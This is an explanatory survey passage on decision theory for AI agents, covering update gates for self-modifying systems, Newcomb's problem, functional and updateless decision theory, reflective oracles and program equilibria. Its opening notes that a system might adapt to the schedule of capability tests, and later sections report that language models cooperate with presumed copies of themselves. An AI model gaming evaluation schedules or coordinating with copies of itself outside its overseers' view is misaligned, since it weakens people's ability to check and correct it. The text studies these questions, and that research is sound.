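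In their example, things go wrong without any trickery. Suppose a system can solve all of ten tasks but takes two minutes over each, and the test allows one minute, so it scores 0. The first update makes it quick at one task and unable to do another, which raises its test score to 1 but lowers the number of tasks it can solve to 9. Four more such updates raise the score to 5 and halve the original number of solvable tasks to 5. The gate correctly approved each update by its own standard. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast such losses could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

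A related problem arises in practice when some developers let coding agents edit their own code and build on the versions that score best on programming tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's score poorly predicts how much its descendants will improve, and proposed judging each version by its descendants' performance instead.

A gate that requires proof makes the opposite error, failing to approve some good updates. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. With a sound proof system, such a gate never approves a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it must fail to approve infinitely many good ones. They suggest combining such one-sided checks with limited tests, restrictions on what an update may change, and occasional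 human judgement, which their theorems do not cover.

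## What is the right choice for an agent that can be predicted?

People and programs may try to predict what an agent will do, and their predictions can determine what it gets. The usual rule of maximising expected utility does not settle what the agent should then do, because decision theorists disagree about what it should expect from each action.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*, box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only box B, and otherwise left it empty. She has already made her prediction and gone.

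*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by how well things would probably turn out, given that the agent takes it. Taking only box B is good evidence that the box is full:

- Taking only box B is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000.
- Taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

An evidential agent therefore takes one box. It would do so with a much worse predictor, as long as she was right more than 50.05% of the time.

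An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its action causes, and its choice cannot change what is in box B. If the box is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so a causal agent takes both. The predictor usually expects this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

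*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, thought both arguments seemed valid. Causal decision theory has since become the academic standard, and economists and game theorists mostly reason the same way.

### Why machines face such problems

Nobody can predict people with 99% accuracy in this way, so the problem long looked like a curiosity. Programs are easier to predict, because anyone with the code can copy, run or read it.

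Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither can influence the other, so a causal agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the predictor.

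Cooperating can have the higher average payoff even when the copies are inexact. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses smaller payoffs, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0. Against an opponent that makes the same choice 90% of the time, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

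Such encounters are becoming common. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two AI agents often run on the same model, partly because users choose from the few most capable ones. Models from different companies also make similar mistakes and strategic choices.

A predictor can also be a crowd of people with a rough idea of how a machine behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that tries out two driving styles, picking careful or aggressive at random each day. Other drivers do not know which to expect and treat the car the same on both kinds of day, so the trial favours careful driving. But once other drivers know that a whole fleet is careful, they cut in front of its cars. Careful driving is then slower than in the trial and loses some of its safety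 advantage. Human drivers have bullied timid driverless cars in practice.

### Where evidential reasoning goes wrong

Evidential agents do better than causal ones in Newcomb's problem, but they can lose by choosing actions that are evidence of a good outcome but don't cause it. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

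If almost all smokers have the lesion and almost no abstainers do, an evidential agent gets the same figures as before, about 11,000 for smoking and 990,000 for abstaining. It therefore abstains and gives up $1,000 for nothing, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. A causal agent takes this into account and smokes.

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential reasoning by arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge avoids this mistake. If the agent can already feel a craving, its decision to smoke is no further evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent following this version of evidential decision theory would smoke, but it would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

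Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case that this defence does not cover. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks the system for $100 million, but only in two situations:

- there is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the system will pay;
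- there is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that it will refuse.

The researcher explains this rule in the request. An evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. But paying does not prevent a scandal, and the researcher asks because the agent would pay. On average, an agent that would pay loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, and one that would refuse loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

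### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule that takes one box, smokes and refuses to pay. All the theories here maximise expected utility, so the agent has to judge how likely each outcome would be if it took an action a. The theories differ in how the agent imagines that situation:

- An *evidential* agent supposes it has learned that it does a, and updates all its beliefs accordingly.
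- A *causal* agent changes its action and whatever the action causes, and keeps everything else fixed.
- A *functional* agent changes the output of its decision procedure and whatever depends on that output, and keeps everything else fixed.

Functional decision theory treats an agent as something like a calculator. If one working calculator shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, another on the far side of the world will give the same answer, because both answers depend on the same sum, though neither calculator affects the other. But if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color.

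Newcomb's predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning, so her prediction depends on the same procedure as the agent's choice. When a functional agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that she predicted this, so it compares 990,000 with 11,000 and takes one box. A lesion does not model anybody's reasoning, so the agent imagines the same risk of cancer whether or not it smokes, and chooses to smoke. It also refuses to pay the researcher, because paying would not change whether there is a scandal.

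A causal agent that could make binding commitments in advance would distinguish the predictor from the lesion. Before the predictor made her prediction, the agent would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause her to fill it. It would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because that would not protect it from cancer.

### Deciding before looking

In some problems, both evidential and causal agents do badly because they update on what they see. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift if it will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

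Once in the city, evidential and causal agents would both keep the money, because the driver has already saved them. They know this, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and she usually leaves them in the desert. An agent that would pay loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while one that would not pay loses $990,000.

In a 2009 blog post, Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory*, which deals with such cases. As Soares and Fallenstein explain it, the agent chooses a whole policy without first updating on its observations, then does what the policy prescribes for those observations. It also treats the policy as the output of every copy or simulation of its algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of functional decision theory that also chooses policies, so the two theories largely agree.

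Updatelessness also protects against blackmail. Suppose a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and an AI system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the system is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so evidential and causal agents pay, which gives the researcher a reason to release it. An updateless agent instead compares the policy of paying, which costs $100 million, with the policy of refusing, which costs nothing because the researcher never releases the virus. It therefore refuses, and would do so even if it saw that the virus was out.

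The same reasoning has a stranger result when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the $1 million in the other box. An evidential agent takes both boxes. It would pay beforehand for a blindfold, because it knows that it will take both if it sees the money, and that the predictor punishes this choice.

### What if a program did something it does not do?

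Functional and updateless agents have to work out what would happen if their own algorithm gave a different output. But a deterministic program gives only one output for a given input, and supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 instead of 7336. Researchers call such suppositions logical counterfactuals.

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent can be wrong about what would happen if it took each action. A program that knows its own source code can take $5 or $10. It looks for proofs about what it will get for each action, and takes the action with the higher proven payoff. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

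1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the 10. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The program's formal system can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.

If the program finds this proof before a more sensible one, it takes the 5. It has made no error in logic. The statement that taking the 10 would yield nothing is true, but only because the program does not take the 10.

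Adding a little randomness does not fix this. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had disrupted it. If it supposes that it takes that action, it concludes that it must be damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action looks bad. Demski and Garrabrant likewise warn that an agent may learn what it will do before it acts, even if it does not know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

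Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways of making logical counterfactuals precise. One extends the causal diagrams that statisticians use, by drawing the agent's algorithm as a point with arrows to everything that depends on it. The agent changes that point and follows the arrows to see what else would change. But nobody knows how to draw the diagram from a detailed description of the world. Drawing it would require recognizing copies of the algorithm that are disguised or written in other programming languages. The diagram would also have to include opponents that only resemble the agent, such as one that does the same thing 80% of the time.

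The other method uses proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o in turn, it looks for a policy π for which it can prove

"if my algorithm outputs π, the outcome is o",

and it adopts the first policy it finds. In the virus example, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent can prove that refusing leads to this outcome, because the researcher's simulation of it would refuse too, so it refuses. It never has to search the world for copies of itself, because the proof does that work.

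This method also avoids the trap in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent could prove that it will not take the 5. It could then also prove "if I take the 5, I get 10", because anything follows from a false premise. It would take the 5 because of that second proof, contradicting the first. So if its formal system is consistent, the agent cannot prove that it will not take the 5, and it takes the 10.

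However, this works only when the method is evaluating the agent that uses it. Consider a program that always chooses "low", though "medium" and "high" would pay more. We can prove that the program never chooses "medium", and from this we can prove that if it chooses "medium", it gets the payoff for "high". The method may then identify "medium" as the program's best choice. The method also needs an unlimited search for proofs, and it fails in worlds with randomness, where no policy provably leads to a particular outcome.

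Being better at prediction can put the agent at a disadvantage. Suppose the agent and a person each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the total is 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is a perfect predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that functional decision theory's main weakness compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks an account of logical counterfactuals. They consider this a technical problem, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an agent that knows its own code may be able to prove what it will do. Considering any other action would then be like asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem, which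 has been proved, were false.

### Objections to functional decision theory

Many causal decision theorists reply to the argument from Newcomb's problem that the predictor rewards irrational people. A predictor could certainly reward a bad decision rule, for example by giving a million dollars to everyone who always chose the alphabetically first option. But Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason.

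The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that functional decision theory gives people bad advice about situations they are already in. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore recommends having children, even though he already exists and his choice cannot change that.

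William MacAskill, another philosopher, offered a starker example in 2019. An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor would have put the bomb there only if she had predicted the agent would take the right box. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent can see the bomb, but under functional decision theory it should still take the left box.

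Defenders reply that an agent disposed to take the left box almost never sees a bomb there. It saves $100 nearly every time and dies once in 10²⁴ cases, which is worthwhile unless it values its life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the agent in the example no longer faces those odds. It knows that it is in the one case in 10²⁴ and that paying $100 would save its life.

The two sides disagree about when to evaluate the choice. The defenders' calculation is correct about which disposition an agent should have before it knows what it will face. But when someone is looking at a bomb and deciding what to do, the most important fact is that the bomb is there, and the calculation leaves that out.

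MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm, since this can depend on how people interpret their outputs. He argued that the theory's advice could reverse abruptly if a predictor changed slightly, from relying on a statistical correlation to modelling the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a prediction to depend partly on the agent's procedure when the predictor's model is imperfect, which could make the change gradual. But this reply is incomplete because they give no way to measure how strong that dependence is.

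### Are commitments enough?

Perhaps causal decision theory needs no replacement. An agent that follows it and hears about Newcomb's predictor early enough will commit itself to taking one box, and a designer who follows it will build machines that refuse blackmail. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that an agent may rationally commit in advance to an act that would be irrational without the commitment.

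Soares and Fallenstein object that a causal agent makes such commitments only when they can cause a better prediction. Suppose an agent will be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma with its copy, using the smaller payoffs above. Before the copying, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it will refuse to make the same change, because the change would no longer affect the copy.

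A blackmailer can exploit this. Suppose the researcher with the virus already has the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. The researcher studies the old code to predict whether the agent will take that chance. A causal agent assumes that it cannot influence a prediction made from its old code. If the researcher has predicted that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and the agent would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. It therefore declines to rewrite itself. If it were sure that the researcher's simulation would also decline, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being changed.

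A developer can prevent much of this by building the commitment in from the start, before there is any code to steal. That weakens, but does not eliminate, the practical case for replacing causal decision theory. The developer would have to anticipate the kinds of situation the commitment should cover. Someone might also base predictions on an earlier version of the system, and a later commitment would not affect those predictions.

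### What reinforcement learners do

Most AI systems have no built-in decision theory, so their behaviour depends on training. Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the reward for each action from experience and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not which action it will draw at random. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5.

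Suppose p is 0.9. The learner earns 9 on average when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it takes both more often. The predictor adjusts to this, and the learner's average reward falls from 9.5 towards 5. The learner would have earned 10 by always taking one box, but taking both looked better at every stage.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. When a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when neither player could gain by deviating alone, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect.

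Some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose Death will wait in whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will visit. The best policy is to visit each with probability 1/2. But a common type of learner takes its currently preferred action nearly every time, so Death learns to wait in the city it prefers. The learner then comes to prefer the other city, and the cycle repeats.

These results depend on the predictor knowing only the learner's probabilities. If she predicted the actual choice with 99% accuracy, the learner would average $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, and would learn to take one. So the same training method can produce behaviour that fits either theory. Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an overseer rewards a system according to the expected value of its actions, the system's behaviour may reflect the overseer's decision theory as well as its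 own.

### Testing language models

Language models can face these problems and also discuss them. DTBench, a test written mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, mainly about agents that face copies or accurate predictions of themselves. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reported in August that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly, so the test no longer distinguishes much among the best models.

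A model can correctly state what each theory recommends without following any of them. DTBench has another 130 questions about models' own attitudes, such as whether they would take one box, and these have no agreed answers. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues cite, found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more.

That finding does not distinguish well between evidential and functional decision theory, since the two often agree. A better test combines Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal study of models from early 2026, found that the major models all take one box and choose to smoke, which is the combination Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. "Thirder" refers to an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a separate puzzle. However, these problems are famous, so the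 models may be repeating answers from their training data.

Answers to less familiar questions are less consistent. Emery Cooper, who checked the DTBench questions, reviewed the ones on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory. On 13 of them, she thought functional decision theory gave the same answer as evidential decision theory, so the model did not fully agree with either. One of the 13 was a disguised version of the smoking lesion, in which Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking.

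Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a one-off prisoner's dilemma ten times at each level. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

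Kundu and colleagues also worked out when cooperation should be stable. In their model, if one player switches strategy, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise doesn't change. With the payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 used earlier, two cooperators each get 2. A player who switched to defecting would expect b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is no better than 2 when b is at least one half. The model reduces to ordinary game theory when b is 0, and when b is 1, each player in effect chooses for both.

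The other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, often reasoning like a causal agent that it had no control over its opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher similarities. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperating as the best way to increase their own payoff, and rarely mentioned the other player's welfare.

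Some of the cooperation depended little on real similarity. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. An opponent might therefore exploit such a model by giving it a false score and defecting while it cooperates.

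## How can agents reason about one another?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor models the agent, but the agent does not need to model the predictor. If Ann and Bob each try to predict the other, Ann's model of Bob has to include Bob's model of Ann, which includes Ann's model of Bob, and so on. Game theorists have mostly avoided this regress by assuming that the players have already settled into a stable pattern. Researchers have since found two ways to handle it. One uses an idealised device that lets agents predict one another consistently, and the other uses programs that read each other's code and prove things about it.

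### The regress

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, each with a copy of the other's code. If Ann's program is going to play heads, Bob's can predict this and play tails. But then Ann's program can predict that and play tails too. For any pair of choices, one player would do better by switching, so the programs can't both predict correctly and choose the best response. If each program runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

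The textbook answer is for each player to toss a coin. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, object that this treats players as special. A game comes with a list of its players, whereas in the real world players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are, and an agent has to find them. The textbook answer also does not explain how players who start out knowing nothing about each other would come to play the equilibrium.

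### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and see every move. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays the best response to its current beliefs. They proved that if every player's prior gives some probability to the strategies the others are using, play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition, which is realizability applied to other agents, a grain of truth.

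The condition is easy to meet in small cases. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) retell an example in which Ann and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If Ann is nearly sure that Bob will start defecting in round 10, her best response is to start in round 9, which is a strategy of the same kind. So each player's best response is always a strategy the other had considered. However, neither player considers strategies that return to cooperation after a defection.

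Larger classes usually fail, because the best response to a whole class of strategies tends to lie outside it. This is why AIXI's hypotheses leave out any world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy does not help. If Bob adds Ann's strategy to the ones he considers, his beliefs change, and so may his best response. Ann then has to add Bob's new strategy, which may change her best response. Ann and Bob need a class that already contains the best responses to itself. Finding a nontrivial one took 22 years, during which several theorems suggested that none existed.

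### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues supplied the missing tool. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle that says whether ordinary programs finish is no help here, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it. A *reflective* oracle can. It takes a program M and a number p, and answers the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the same oracle:

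- if the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
- if it is less than p, the oracle answers no;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always said no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be false. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow any answer.

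An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions with payoffs from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of the first action − value of the second + 1) / 2

and asks whether this probability is above one half. If the answer is yes, it takes the first action, and otherwise the second.

In matching pennies, suppose Ann plays heads with probability a and Bob with probability b. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b, so her program outputs 1 with probability b. Bob's outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above one half, the oracle's answers would make Ann always play heads. Bob's program would then never output 1, so he would always play tails and b would be 0, a contradiction. If b were below one half, Ann would always play tails and Bob would always play heads, so b would be 1, also a contradiction. So b must be one half, and the same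 reasoning applies to a. The agents' play is random because the oracle's answers are random, not because either agent set out to randomise.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist and that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium. Each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment, so the theory does not require a list of players. But many games have several equilibria, and each can result from some reflective oracle. The theory therefore does not explain which one the agents will play, because that depends on the choice of oracle.

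### From oracles to approximations

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein applied the idea to long interactions in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They considered the class of all environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can produce. An agent with access to the oracle can carry out the best policy for any suitable prior over this class. The class therefore includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind, so each agent has its grain of truth.

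Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on players who explore. They supply the missing proof for repeated games with known payoffs. For other games they rely on Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They show that in any computable game, the probability that each player is within a given margin of its best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know the rules at the start, or even that other players exist.

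The strategies are also limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on what a strategy would do, though nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is. This is much better than the original construction, which seemed as though it might not allow even this kind of approximation, but it is not a practical algorithm.

The earlier impossibility theorems still hold, but they make assumptions that this class violates. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for instance, added a tiny random amount to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it, and the added amounts almost always break the tie. Each player then has a definite best move, which an opponent who had learned to predict it would exploit. Wyeth and colleagues do not allow such arbitrary adjustments, and their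 oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

The weakest assumption is that everyone consults the same oracle. If Ann's oracle breaks ties differently from Bob's, her predictions will describe a Bob who uses her oracle rather than the real Bob. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also see no convincing reason for a player to adopt an equilibrium strategy before learning anything. For example, someone whose opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually played rock will sensibly play paper.

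### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far have beliefs about the world and the other players, but they treat their own choices as separate from both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. After taking action a, the agent updates the weight w of each universe λ by Bayes' rule, just as it would after observing something:

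new w(λ) = w(λ) × λ(a) / ρ(a)

Here λ(a) is the probability that the universe gave the action, and ρ(a) is the average of that probability over all universes. An *embedded best response* is the policy with the highest expected reward when the agent predicts the results of each action in this way. It follows evidential decision theory, since the agent treats its action as evidence about the rest of the world.

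Suppose the agent plays one prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if they differ. It gives a weight of 0.4 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.1 to each universe where they differ. If it cooperates, it rules out the universes where it defects, so the probability that the other player cooperates becomes 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Likewise, if it defects, the other player defects with probability 0.8. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the other player would think the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever it did itself, so it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

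Such weights could come from a preference for simple hypotheses. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, describing a universe with two copies of it takes only a few more, whereas a universe with two unrelated agents may take another 1,000. The paper proves that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, though possibly very little. In the example, the agent cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.75 to the other player matching its choice, and the result doesn't guarantee a link that strong.

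The paper's other main results depend on a grain of truth, which now has to cover the agent itself. When this condition holds, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, and agents who meet repeatedly end up close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each policy is nearly the best according to that agent's beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects does not find out whether its opponent would have cooperated if the agent had. Under further conditions, the agents approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they are right about how similar they are. The paper also proves that suitable classes of universes exist, using either reflective oracles or a new kind of predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor.

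Cooperation is thus possible and sometimes rational for these agents, but not guaranteed. The paper offers them as an idealised picture of large AI models, which also predict alternating sequences of their own actions and observations. This is only an analogy, and the paper has no theorem about what such models will do.

### Programs that read each other

An agent with access to its opponent's code can base its choice on what the code does, without waiting to learn from experience. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one:

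U₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ U₁(π′, π₂) and U₂(π₁, π₂) ≥ U₂(π₁, π′), for every program π′

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program called CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so both players submitting CliqueBot is a program equilibrium, even though mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the ordinary game.

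CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the code makes it defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts it with FairBot, which looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a time-limited version of FairBot called DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects.

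It is hard to see what two such programs would do. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and the other is waiting for a proof about the first. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the searches would run out and both programs would defect. In fact both cooperate if k is large enough. Ignoring the limit on length for a moment, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate":

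1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The first program will then find a proof that the second cooperates, so it will cooperate. The second will cooperate for the same reason.
3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The programs' proof system can establish this by examining their code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself.
5. Both searches find the proof, and both programs cooperate.

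Löb's theorem, which prevented an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, makes cooperation possible here. The argument depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof, so the programs can otherwise differ and can even be written in different programming languages. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₙP mean "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If the system proves

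□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k), for every k above some threshold,

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some possibly higher threshold. The function f must grow at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of k. For two DUPOCs f(k) is just k, so they cooperate once k is large enough.

Trying every string in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof. Oesterheld has argued that it is more efficient for programs to simulate each other, but careless simulation brings back the endless loop. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs try the right proof first, they can cooperate in a fraction of a second.

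### Surprises

Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with a large k defect against each other, because the argument above also works when P is "both programs defect". This happens even though CUPOD seems the more cooperative program, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. With a small k, CUPOD can cooperate even with a program that always defects. CUPOD(10) does this because no proof that the opponent will defect fits into ten characters.

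Another program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". Two of these programs also cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to wait forever. Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could learn from such results, and that an organisation about to open its internal rules to inspection should first move from a policy like CUPOD's to one like DUPOC's. The comparison is loose, because a company's rules rarely determine its behaviour as exactly as code determines a program's.

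Even experts make mistakes in this kind of reasoning. One of the paper's programs, meant to avoid exploitation, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues posed an easy exercise asking what happens when it plays a program that always cooperates, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, showed that this answer is wrong. If the program found a proof of the statement, it would defect. "If I cooperate" would then be false, which would make the whole statement true. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem this means it is provable. So the program defects, even though its opponent always cooperates.

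Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Each program's definition is the other's with cooperation and defection exchanged, but a proof system might not treat the two actions alike, so Duclaux and colleagues built one that does. Its axioms assign the code 0 to one action and 1 to the other, without specifying which. Exchanging the actions throughout any proof then gives another proof of the same length, so DUPOC and CUPOD must play opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the value of k.

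This result holds for their particular proof system. They checked it and their other results in the proof assistant Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. A few matches remain undecided because their outcomes depend on how long a proof must be to show that another search of the same length fails.

### Which equilibrium, and on whose terms?

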